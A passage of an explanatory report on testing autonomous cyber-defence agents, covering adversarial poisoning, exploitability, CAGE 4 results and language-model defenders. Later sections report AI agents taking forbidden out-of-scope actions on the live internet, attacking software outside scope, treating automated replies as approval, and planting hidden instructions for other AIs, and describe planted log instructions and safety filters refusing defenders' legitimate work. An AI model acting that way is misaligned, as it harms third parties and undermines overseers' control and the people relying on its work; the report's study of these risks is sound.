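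The attacker in that experiment knew the whole network. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker much less information. It could observe 34 of the network's 100 machines in one version and 51 in the other, and it had no access to the agent's model. It trained a substitute model on the part of the network it could observe and used this to choose up to two false alarms and two concealed infections per step. Without tampering, the best agents saved 92 machines in one version and 82 in the other. The attacker could poison the agents' training despite its limited view.

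In the same experiments, testing only with random errors would have made the agents seem much more robust than they were. Their detector already missed 10% of infections, and Han and colleagues report that missing as many as 25% had no obvious effect on the final results. But the agents could not tolerate a small number of deliberately chosen errors.

The proposed countermeasure reverses the attacker's calculation. The defender looks for changes to the reported state that make the agent's preferred action look best, and trains on the altered data. This reduced the effect of tampering and did little harm when there was none. But it adjusts the data to favour the action the agent already prefers, so it could hide a real event that should change its choice.

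Freezing the policy prevents this kind of tampering after deployment, but it also gives attackers a fixed target to study. Miles expects military agents to operate where poor connectivity and safety rules limit retraining, so their policies may have to stay frozen for long periods.

### Measuring what an attacker could gain

Exploitability measures how much an attacker gains by switching from his current attack to the best one against a given defender. Suppose an organisation has several defending policies and picks policy i with probability pᵢ for each incident. The attacker currently uses attack j with probability qⱼ, and his payoff when they meet is Aᵢⱼ. Then

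E(p, q) = maxⱼ Σᵢ pᵢAᵢⱼ − Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼAᵢⱼ.

The first term is the average payoff of the best attack, and the second is the average payoff the attacker gets now.

For example, suppose the payoff is the number of hosts the defender loses, and the defender has two policies. Guard protects the shortest route to the main server, and Search looks for quiet intruders elsewhere.

| Defender | Fast attack | Slow attack |
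|---|---|---|
| Guard | 2 | 10 |
| Search | 8 | 4 |

If the organisation always uses Guard and the attacker uses the fast attack, the organisation loses two hosts. The attacker could take ten by switching to the slow attack, so the exploitability is 8. If the organisation instead uses Guard a third of the time and Search two thirds of the time, the fast attack takes (2 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 6 hosts on average, and the slow attack takes (10 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 6. The exploitability is then zero, and knowing the probabilities does not help the attacker as long as they can't tell which policy is running.

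A score of zero does not mean that the defence is good, since this organisation still loses six hosts per attack. The formula can also give zero for a bad choice of defender. If the organisation always uses Guard and the attacker already uses the slow attack, the attacker takes ten hosts each time but has nothing to gain by switching. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which takes the larger of what the attacker and the defender could each gain by switching. By that definition, the exploitability in this case is 6, because changing from Guard to Search would save six hosts.

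The two sets of probabilities form a Nash equilibrium when neither side can gain by switching. In the example, this happens when the organisation uses Guard a third of the time and the attacker uses each attack half the time.

### Training attackers and defenders in turn

Training a defender to handle new attacks can lead back to an earlier defender if each defender is trained against the latest attacker and each attacker against the latest defender. In the table, the best attack on Guard is the slow one, and the best defence against the slow attack is Search. The best attack on Search is the fast one, and the best defence against the fast attack is Guard again. Each new defender beats the latest attacker but is weak against the previous one.

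Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, use a method called double oracle, which keeps the earlier policies. Starting with Guard and the fast attack, it would go as follows:

1. Train the best attacker that can be found against the current defenders. Against Guard, this is the slow attack.
2. Train the best defender that can be found against the attackers' current mixture. The attacker now prefers the slow attack, so this is Search.
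3. Run every defender against every attack, fill in the payoff table and solve it for an equilibrium. The defender's probabilities are now 1/3 and 2/3.
4. Repeat the search against these mixtures, and stop when neither side can find an improvement.

Suppose the next search finds a third attack that takes nine hosts against Guard and six against Search. It takes seven on average against the current mixture, one more than the other attacks do, so the exploitability is 1. Adding this attack to the table and solving it again reduces the use of Guard to two ninths and limits the average loss to about 6.7 hosts. The next training run looks for a defender that does better than this mixture.

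Training a new policy in each round is slow, and Palmer and colleagues speed it up with potential-based reward shaping. In its standard form, the trainer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ estimates how promising a state is. For example, an attacker could receive an early reward for getting closer to its target. Over a whole episode, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), provided that Φ is zero at the end. The agent can't change its starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Palmer and colleagues also use several learning methods to search for responses, since one method may easily find an attack that another misses.

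Filling in the table also takes a lot of simulation. Ten defenders and ten attacks, at 1,000 episodes per pair, require 100,000 episodes. Lanier and colleagues reduce this by simulating the pairs that matter most to the equilibrium and predicting the payoffs for the rest. They start from a known guarantee that if no payoff in the table is wrong by more than τ, the equilibrium calculated from it has a true exploitability of at most 2τ. For example, if every payoff is accurate to within half a host, the true exploitability is at most one host. The guarantee covers only attacks that are already in the table.

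### What a negative exploitability means

BAE Systems developed the framework for the ARCD programme. According to Miles, it reduced exploitability in CAGE 2 from 39.52 to −12.50 when the search used a PPO attacker. In PrimAITE, where the search used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the most successful attacks, exploitability fell 81%, from 0.01938 to 0.0036. The two gyms use different scales, so these figures don't show which gym's defenders were safer.

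True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep the current attack and gain nothing. A negative measured exploitability means the search ended with an attack that did worse than the current one. In the example with Guard and Search, the attacker takes six hosts against the equilibrium mixture. If a search missed the third attack and returned one that takes five, the measured exploitability would be −1, while the true value would be at least 1.

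In CAGE 2, the PPO search found a profitable attack before the defenders were improved and none afterwards. Miles describes this less accurately as a 132% reduction and says red was unable to win. The result is useful evidence that attacks of the kind PPO tends to find are no longer profitable, but it does not rule out others. The remaining 0.0036 in PrimAITE is also only a minimum.

The CAGE 4 results from Masukawa and colleagues show how misleading a failed search can be. The second H-MARL version lost 941 points to the default attacker but only 315 to the PPO attacker. If the defender's loss counts as the attacker's payoff, the PPO search gives an exploitability of −626. The same defender lost 2,242 points to the language-model attacker, so its exploitability is at least 1,301. An evaluator who had used only PPO would have concluded that the attacker had nothing to gain.

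### Several defenders on one network

A large network may need several defending agents, each responsible for one part of it. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues say that single agents don't scale well to large company networks, and they describe CAGE 4 as a test of using several. The agents in CAGE 4 share one reward, but each sees only its own part of the network.

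For any one agent, the others are part of the environment. With two agents, the probability that agent 1's action a₁ leads from state s to state s′ is

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where π₂ is agent 2's policy and the sum covers every action a₂ it might take. If training changes agent 2's policy, the same action by agent 1 has different consequences. Agent 1 may learn to ignore an infected server because agent 2 always cleans it, while agent 2 is learning to leave that server to agent 1. The shared reward then falls for both, without showing which agent should have acted.

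This instability disappears once training ends and every policy is fixed, but it returns when someone retrains or replaces one of the agents. In ARCD's work on a ship's control system, two agents that trained together settled into different roles, with one containing infections and the other removing them. If an operator replaced the second agent with one that specialised in containment, neither would remove infections, even if both had performed very well with their previous partners.

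Two agents can also cause harm together that neither would cause alone. Suppose a company has two login servers, each with its own agent, and either server can handle all the staff. Each agent wrongly isolates its server 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both servers are down 0.25% of the time. But an attacker who can trigger both errors at once can lock out all the staff whenever he likes. As with the gateways in the 2017 workshop's example, testing either agent on its own would not reveal the problem.

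### Coordination in CAGE 4

The scores from CAGE 4 suggest that coordination can help but is difficult to learn. H-MARL divides the defence into smaller tasks, and either an expert's rule or a learned policy decides which task each agent works on. In tests by Masukawa and colleagues against the default attacker, H-MARL lost 133 points with the expert's rule and 941 in the second version, presumably the one with the learned policy. Agents that trained independently, each using only its own observations, lost 171. The learned coordinator may have been a poor example, so this is weak evidence against learned coordination in general.

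Rice and colleagues found that the CAGE 4 simulator discards any new order to an agent that is still carrying out an earlier one, which can take several steps. The simulator gives no error message, and the observation described in the documentation does not show that the agent is busy. The score still drops by one point for every discarded restore order.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert both contain code that checks whether an agent is busy. When the researchers switched off this check, KEEP lost about 100 more points per episode and H-MARL Expert lost 146 more. H-MARL Expert's agents carried out exactly the same actions, so its loss more than doubled without any change in what happened on the network.

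Lost orders can also do real damage. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor that could overrule the agents, and compared sending its orders immediately with waiting until the agent was free. Against the default attacker, waiting improved KEEP's score by 25 points and H-MARL Expert's by 28, and a large part of that came from avoiding penalties for discarded restores. Against their more destructive attacker, waiting improved the scores by 173 and 316 points, and avoided penalties explained little of the gain. Testing the supervisor only against the default attacker would have made lost orders look like a minor inefficiency.

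The agents' own random choices made a large difference as well. KEEP's policy is stochastic, and Rice and colleagues attribute about 89% of the variation between its episodes to its random draws and their consequences. Over the same 100 simulated scenarios, two identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points on average. The top two entries on the competition's leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart, so their order could easily have been due to luck.

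H-MARL Expert beat KEEP by a much larger margin in these tests, about 51 points, but 40 of those came from the one-point penalty for restores. Using fewer restores may well be a real advantage, since restores interrupt people's work, but it is weak evidence of which team is better at stopping an intruder. Evaluators also can't tell from the shared score whether a team lost because one agent failed or because its agents interfered with each other. To find out, they would have to replace one agent at a time and record how the others' actions change.

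## Defenders built on large language models

The CAGE 4 defenders described so far all choose from a list of actions that the simulator's designers wrote. An agent built on a large language model can compose its own commands. It needs no training in a cyber gym, so it has no chance to learn one simulator's quirks. Its behaviour is still hard to predict, but for other reasons.

### From a log entry to a command

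Suppose a workstation suddenly contacts eleven other machines. The program that calls the model collects the alerts and log entries as text and adds them after a prompt, a set of standing instructions that describe the agent's job, its tools and the required form of its answers. The model continues this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models write out some reasoning before answering. If the answer requests a tool, such as one that lists the workstation's processes, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

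The program that runs the language model also shapes what the agent does. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, put language models in charge of CAGE 4's defenders. If their program could not interpret a model's answer, the agent did nothing for that step. Another developer might have repeated the request or fallen back on a playbook, and the same model would then have defended the network differently. To save tokens, the program sent the model only the standing instructions and the current observation at each step. The observation included the agent's last action and its result but no earlier actions, so an agent could retry a failed plan with no record of having tried it.

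### An open set of actions

An evaluator can list the 145 actions in CAGE 2 and check what each would do to a network, but can't do this for every command a language model could write. A command of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms. Nearly all are nonsense, but the rest are still too many to list. Developers can avoid this problem by accepting only a few named actions, as Castro and colleagues did. The agent then has no more options than a trained one, but it also can't write a response that its developers left out.

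Recent models can go well beyond a list of actions if their developers let them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several OpenAI models a goal on a hardened simulated network and no method for reaching it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, building or repairing their own tools on the way. This was an attack task, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. But the ability to work out a method is general, so a defender built on the same model and given similar freedom could also respond in ways its operator had never considered.

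### The same alert and a different response

A model gives each possible next token a score and usually picks one at random, with higher scores more likely. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the next token decides between "isolate", with a score of 2, and "inspect", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the agent isolates the machine 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. The two choices also lead to different observations, so two runs that begin with the same alert may soon have little in common.

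At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. This removes most of the variation, but a model that runs on a supplier's computers may still give different answers to the same text, because rounding varies slightly with the other requests those computers are handling.

Even an agent that always gave the same answer to the same text could respond differently to a slight rewording. Castro and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt for one language-model agent, which worked alongside four defenders that followed CAGE 4's default strategy. The table gives the average scores, where lower is worse.

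| Model | Task and answer format | With example answers | With examples and the role of an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4,620 | −4,349.5 | −4,307 |
| GPT-4o mini | −2,888 | −3,219 | −3,810 |
| o1-mini | −3,890.5 | −3,243.5 | −3,022 |

The longest prompt improved o1-mini's score by about 870 points and worsened GPT-4o mini's by about 920. The researchers adopted this prompt and then used GPT-4o mini for their main comparison with trained agents, so that model was using the worst of its three prompts. Each test had only two episodes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

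The model can also misinterpret a single word. When the prompt did not define the action "Remove", which deletes malicious processes, the model took it to mean disconnecting the machine. An operator who read "remove" in the agent's log would probably not have noticed the misunderstanding.

### When the supplier changes the model

A trained policy stays the same until its owner retrains or replaces it, but the supplier of a rented language model may replace it while the organisation's prompt, tools and network stay the same. Models can perform very differently on the same network. AISI found that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the hardened network where both Astra models succeeded.

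Operators can ask for a fixed version of a model, as *COHORT* did by using the version of GPT-5.4 mini dated 17 March 2026. This postpones the problem, since suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. An organisation can keep a model for as long as it likes if it runs the model on its own computers, but only if the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the model. AISI found that leading models with published weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

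### Language models against trained agents in CAGE 4

In their main experiment, Castro and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to control all five defenders and compared this team with one using KEEP, the trained graph-network design that did well in the CAGE 4 competition. Each team faced several scripted attackers, including a stealthy one and one that focused on disrupting services, for two episodes of 500 steps.

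The language-model team scored −2,547 on average, with a standard deviation of 499, and the trained team scored −493, with a standard deviation of 96. Each standard deviation is about a fifth of the team's average loss, so the language models were no more erratic in proportion to their losses. But these figures seem to pool the different attackers, and two episodes are too few to separate a defender's own randomness from the effect of the attacker.

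Against an attacker that concentrated on high-privilege access and "impact" actions, the language models scored worse than a team that did nothing. Castro and colleagues blame the scoring, which counts lost service but not how much of the network the attacker controls. Their criticism is fair, but CAGE 4 also deducts points for blocked traffic and restored machines, so the defenders may have caused some of the loss themselves.

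The researchers also compared KEEP with an agent using o3-mini, the best-scoring model in their tests. KEEP mostly monitored, waited and removed malicious processes. The o3-mini agent kept placing decoys and inspecting machines, but avoided restoring them. Castro and colleagues suspect their prompt caused this, because it described how restoring a machine disrupts users. The prompt also left out the option to wait. Rice and colleagues found that CAGE 4 discards orders to an agent that is still busy, so an agent that cannot wait will waste some of its orders.

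Other errors came from misreading messages. The defenders in CAGE 4 can send one another a single byte at each step, and the researchers used its eight bits to report where an agent had seen malicious activity, how badly its own part of the network was compromised and whether it was busy. The language model sometimes attributed a message to the wrong agent or misjudged the level of compromise, whereas a conventional program would read the same byte correctly every time. The model also sometimes changed the definition of an action it had just chosen.

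The gap in scores is weak evidence about current models. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, its prompt did not mention the scoring, and KEEP had trained on this scenario. Speed is a more lasting difference. An average experiment took 45 seconds with trained agents and 78 minutes with the fastest language model. A restore can take half an hour on a real network, so a few seconds of delay may not matter, but they could when malware spreads within seconds. Some researchers combine the two kinds of agent. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a language model guides a reinforcement-learning defender.

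### Writing commands for real network equipment

*COHORT* tested a use of language models closer to what a security team would want. The agents wrote actual configuration commands for an emulated network that ran the real software of commercial firewalls and routers. One agent read a report of a completed attack and suggested a defence, another turned the suggestion into at most 20 commands, and a third criticised the result. This process could run for up to five rounds. The researchers then repeated the attack. A defence succeeded if fewer steps of the attack worked and the compromised machine could still reach both another machine on the local network and a website.

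This approach is slower and more cautious than the autonomous defence described so far, because engineers review each defence before anyone applies it to a live network. The success rates still suggest what would happen without that review. The researchers collected 1,782 attempts across four attacks and three network sizes.

| Version | Defence succeeded | Connections still worked |
|---|---|---|
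| One agent doing everything | 10.7% | 92.0% |
| Separate agents, criticism ignored | 38.6% | 94.3% |
| Separate agents, criticism used | 46.7% | 88.0% |

In the full version, 12% of the defences broke a connection, and another 41% left the connections intact but did nothing to hinder the attack. Acting on the criticism made success more likely, but it also doubled the share of defences that broke a connection, from about 6%. All three versions used the same model, which means much of the agent's reliability depended on how its developers had divided the work.

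The results also varied widely with the kind of defence. Restricting what users and programs could do on a machine worked in 63% of 341 attempts, and blocking particular applications worked in 82% of 39. Filtering traffic at network devices worked in only about 6% of 139. The filtering rules were usually well formed and followed good practice, but the agents put them on a device that the attack did not pass through, or placed a rule denying traffic after one that already allowed it. The critic could find errors in the text of a rule but could not tell whether the rule was in the right place, which became clear only when the attack ran again.

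The success rates probably overstate the agents' ability. The two connection tests would detect a blocked network but not the loss of a program that someone needs for a weekly report, and the most successful kinds of defence worked by disabling or restricting programs. The attacker also repeated its original steps whatever the defenders did, whereas a real intruder who found one program blocked might use another.

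*COHORT* does not compare language models with trained agents, so it can't show which are better. It gives some evidence that language models can defend networks of different sizes. The success rate was 49% on the small and medium networks and 43% on the large one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trained agents often need special designs to run on a larger network at all.

### Whether stated reasons make an agent easier to predict

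Castro and colleagues present explanations as an advantage of language models, because a trained agent outputs only numbers. Each of their agents returned an action and a reason for it. They grouped 499 of these reasons by similarity and found four sensible themes, such as inspecting a machine after a decoy had failed. Someone who had read these reasons could make some useful guesses about what the agents would do in similar situations.

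However, even a sensible reason may not be what led to the action. A model writes its answer from start to finish, so if the format puts the action before the reason, the reason cannot have influenced the action. Reasoning that comes first can influence the action, but may leave out other factors that did too. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Similarly, a defender might isolate a machine because it resembles an example in the prompt, but give an unusual login as the reason.

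An operator can test an agent's stated reason for an action by changing the fact the agent cited. If the agent isolated a machine "because the login happened at 3 a.m.", the operator can give it the same alert with a login at 3 p.m. If the agent still isolates the machine, the hour was not decisive. A hundred such trials would show much more about the agent's habits than the same number of explanations, although they would take more work.

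An agent's stated reasons can also be wrong about the network. An agent may truthfully report that it added a rule to stop stolen files from leaving, but have added it to the wrong firewall. Most of *COHORT*'s traffic filters would have looked right to someone who read only their purpose. Stated reasons are therefore more useful for guessing an agent's next choice than for predicting its effect.

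The agents' stated reasons are still worth keeping. When an agent misreads a message from another agent, its stated reason may reveal the mistake, as happened in CAGE 4, whereas a trained network that misread an input would leave only the resulting action. The stated reason helps an investigator after an incident, but it helps beforehand only if someone has time to read it before the action takes effect.

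### Instructions planted in logs

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the attacker's traces in the same stream of text. Attackers control some of that text, because logs record file names, web requests and the usernames entered in login attempts. If one of these includes a sentence such as "ignore this machine", the model may treat it as an instruction. A trained defender that receives 52 bits can also be misled about the state of the network, but nobody can give it instructions.

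Developers can label log entries as untrusted, remove free text from them, or train the model to disregard commands in the data. Removing text can also remove evidence an analyst needs, such as a suspicious file name. Labels and training reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. If a model ignores a planted instruction 99% of the time and an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

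The attacker can also be an AI agent. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attacking agent under test that, in July 2026, tried to leave hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. Besides hiding an intruder, a planted instruction could, for example, cause the defender to isolate a healthy server.

### Refusals during an incident

Suppliers train their models to refuse requests that might help an attacker, and often add separate filters to block such requests. A defender's requests can look similar because they contain the attacker's commands and malicious programs.

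In July 2026 autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its security team tried to analyse the attacker's actions with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests. The team then used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on the company's own computers. With it, they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. This account comes from the company alone, and neither the disclosure nor Fortune (2026) names the commercial models that refused.

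People directed that analysis, and they could switch models when the first ones refused. An autonomous defender could do so only if its developers had prepared an alternative. Otherwise the program might treat a refusal as an answer it can't interpret, and the agent would do nothing, as in the CAGE 4 experiments. Tests on ordinary logs probably wouldn't reveal this, because refusals are more likely when the logs contain real attack code. An attacker who knew about the filters could leave such code behind to trigger a refusal.

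A supplier can also set different limits for different customers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that when the company flags a user as potentially high-risk, it can make the model refuse more of that user's requests. This is a sensible precaution against criminals, but a security team that submits malicious code every day might also be flagged, and its agent could then start refusing work it did the week before.

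Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident, defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves. Running the model themselves avoids the supplier's filters and keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the organisation. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but the organisation can find out which ones beforehand.

### Actions outside the task

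An agent may also do more than its operator asked. The best measurements come from AISI's tests of attacking agents. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model in its cyber evaluations sometimes cheated. It defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or expressly forbidden action to achieve the task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

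A week later AISI found more serious behaviour in ten of its 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In each of the ten, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

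Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often each model would do this again, because the runs were not independent and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. Some agents found and reused what earlier agents had left online.

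The conditions also made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the suppliers' misuse filters. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. Agents also went beyond the task in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

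AISI later examined this behaviour in a simulation where no action could reach a real system, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI's own summary confirms that Astra did this more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Astra still occasionally attacked other systems after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

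Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A defender that must ask before acting could make the same mistake if its operator's system sends automatic replies.

OpenAI, by contrast, found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. It also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results can be right because the tests used different tasks and safeguards. An organisation that moved its agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra might therefore see fewer violations in one kind of work and more in another. AISI and OpenAI both warn that a model may behave differently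 when it detects that it is being tested.

We can't infer from these rates how often a defender would leave its scope. The agents had orders to break into something, the tasks were hard, and their suppliers' usual protections were off. A defender would normally have those protections, and it has less reason to attack a stranger's software when it is asked to contain an intruder. The agents' persistence may still carry over to defenders. A defender that cannot stop an intrusion with its permitted tools might change a supplier's settings or use an administrator's password it has found in a log, and either could look like progress on its task.

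A defender would also start with far more access than the attacking agents had. It may hold administrator rights over the whole network from its first day, so a rare lapse could do a lot of damage. If it handled 20 incidents a day and went beyond its scope in one out of 1,000, it would lapse about once every 50 days. The true rate is unknown, because neither Castro and colleagues nor *COHORT* measured how often their defenders went beyond the task. *COHORT* comes closest to a warning, remarking that a routine run exposed a known weakness through which software can escape from its container, the sealed environment it runs in. The paper concludes that such agents are safe to use only in isolation and with human review of their output.

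## Testing an agent before deployment

Even on a small simulated network, nobody can test a defensive agent in every situation it might meet. The agent's observation in CAGE 2 has 52 bits, which allows 4.5 quadrillion possible values. A computer that checked the agent's response to a million of them every second would need over 140 years to finish. Many of these observations never occur, and if only one in a thousand could, the computer would finish in 52 days. But the results would show only which action the agent chooses after each observation, not what that action does to the network.

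There are far more cases to test when sequences are considered. An agent with memory may respond to earlier observations as well as the current one, and two observations in a row have up to 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, possible combinations of values. Even if the agent has no memory, the damage depends on the order of events. An attacker with ten options at each of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ possible attacks. Testers therefore have to run a sample of episodes and use it to draw conclusions about the rest.

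### What a clean run of tests can establish

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of episodes, where a failure might be isolating a healthy server. The probability that n independent episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n test episodes without a failure, statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because fewer than 5% of such tests would be free of failures if the true rate were higher. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the agent may still fail as often as three times in 1,000. If a large network raises 1,000 alarms a day and each counts as one episode, that rate would mean three wrongful isolations a day. Showing that the agent fails less than once in 100,000 episodes takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure.

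At the speeds assumed earlier for training, a simulator can run 300,000 episodes of 100 steps in just over eight hours, while the same test on an emulated network would take 57 years. Testers can therefore make their strongest statistical claims only about simulated networks, which are the least realistic.

A single failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 474,000 episodes in total instead of 300,000. If the developers correct the agent after the failure, they have a new policy and the count starts again from zero. The count also restarts when someone retrains the agent or a supplier replaces its language model.

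The bound also assumes that the developers chose the agent before the test. An agent that fails in three out of 1,000 episodes on average has a 5% chance of passing a 1,000-episode test without a failure. If the developers test 20 such agents, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, and they may then deploy that one as the safest. To avoid this, they can choose an agent using one set of episodes and test it on a new set.

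Hicks and colleagues recommend training several agents with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's sequence of random events) and reporting confidence intervals. Repeated training measures how reliable the training method is, which matters because in one of Bates and colleagues' experiments, two of the 25 identically trained agents did far worse than the rest. But an organisation deploys one particular policy, and it needs to test that policy over many episodes to estimate its failure rate.

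### When the live network differs from the test

The bound of 3/n describes episodes like those in the test. Suppose a fraction f of live incidents are of a kind that the test left out, such as alarms during the monthly payroll run. In the worst case the agent fails in all of them, so the most one can say about its live failure rate is that it is below

(1 − f) × 3/n + f.

If f is 1%, this limit is about 1.3% after 1,000 clean episodes and 1.0% after 300,000, so nearly all of the extra testing is wasted. Adding a few hundred payroll incidents to the test would reduce the limit much more, but the testers would have to know that payroll matters.

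Nor does the bound apply to an attacker who chooses what the agent meets, since he can cause a rare failure every time.

The episodes must also be independent, and reusing random seeds can undermine this. If every episode used the same seed, a deterministic agent would play the same episode each time, and 1,000 clean episodes would provide no more evidence than one.

### How the set-up changes the result

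*Beyond CAGE* (2022) compared several defenders for CAGE 2 and found that their scores overlapped heavily. Running 5,000 episodes instead of 1,000 did not narrow the spread. This is expected because extra episodes make the average more certain without making individual episodes more alike. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is 0.63 points over 1,000 episodes and 0.28 points over 5,000. One agent may therefore be reliably better than another on average even though its score in a single episode is hard to predict.

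The competition's organisers had fixed the seed for their own evaluation, and the spread was much smaller, with 95% confidence intervals ranging from ±0.59 to ±1.63 points. A fixed seed makes a comparison easier to repeat, but it can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. *Beyond CAGE* also reports an informal observation that the defenders' ranking stayed the same across seeds.

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) reran the official CAGE 2 evaluation for two leading entries, from the teams Cardiffuni and Mindrake. They ran 1,000 episodes for each combination of three attackers and three episode lengths. Their results broadly agreed with the official ones, but they could not reproduce the exact numbers, even with the organisers' evaluation script and the original agents.

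Problems with method are common in this research. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and looked for 11 methodological pitfalls. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. The most common, found in 71.2% of the papers, concerned policy convergence, the point at which further training stops changing the policy. If developers stop training before that point, a slightly longer run might produce an agent that behaves quite differently.

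Only 27 of the 66 papers fully described the states, actions, transitions and rewards of their environment. Without that description, another team cannot rebuild the test and check the result. The review covers security research in general and excludes systems with several learning agents. Only seven of the papers are about autonomous cyber defence. Several of the review's researchers helped write the workshop guidance by Hicks and colleagues, so the two works do not independently support the same advice.

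Other settings can also affect how language-model agents perform in tests. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, government bodies from several countries ran two openly available models on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, starting from a temperature of 0.7 and ten attempts per task. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no additional successes.

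The agents also ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tests measured whether the agents could complete tasks, so the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were. In a safety test of a defender, a fault could make the agent look safer than it is. For example, if a bug prevents the "isolate" command from working, the agent can order every server isolated and the test will record no interruption.

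Another part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and used two language models to judge whether agents had behaved safely. The judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages. Even the lower rate means about 230 disagreements in 1,000 episodes, so developers could not use that judge's verdicts to show that an agent fails in fewer than three of them. The exercise was small and did not test any cyber-defence agents, but developers who use a model to review such an agent's logs will probably have the same difficulty.

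### QinetiQ's test process

The British military research programme ARCD tried to organise such tests. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1* (2023) reports that the team led by QinetiQ had identified twenty research questions the government would need to answer before it could evaluate these agents. In April 2025 QinetiQ published an outline of the test process it had developed for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The process has six phases and runs in cycles of evaluation and refinement. At each stage, evaluators identify the main risks, estimate them and update the estimates as evidence comes in.

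QinetiQ judged agents by mission success criteria, which measure how well the network's users could do their jobs. A commander can understand "messages arrived on time" more easily than a reward of −493. The ARCD team's slides from Black Hat, a security conference, arrange QinetiQ's measures in levels, from agent and system behaviour up to mission objectives. If messages arrive late, the lower levels can help diagnose the problem by showing whether the attacker or the defender blocked them.

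The evaluators compared the following conditions:

- no attack and no defender, as a baseline;
- an attack without a defender, to measure the damage;
- an attack with a defender, to measure the recovery;
- a defender without an attack, to measure any harm the defender does by itself.

They also tested how well each agent coped with different scenarios.

The last condition in the list is easy to neglect and can reverse the verdict. Suppose 98% of messages arrive on time in the baseline, 60% under attack without a defender, and 85% under attack with one. The defender appears to be worth 25 percentage points. But if only 90% arrive when the defender runs without an attack, it costs eight points on every quiet day. If attacks are under way for a fraction a of the time, the defender helps overall only when

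25a > 8(1 − a),

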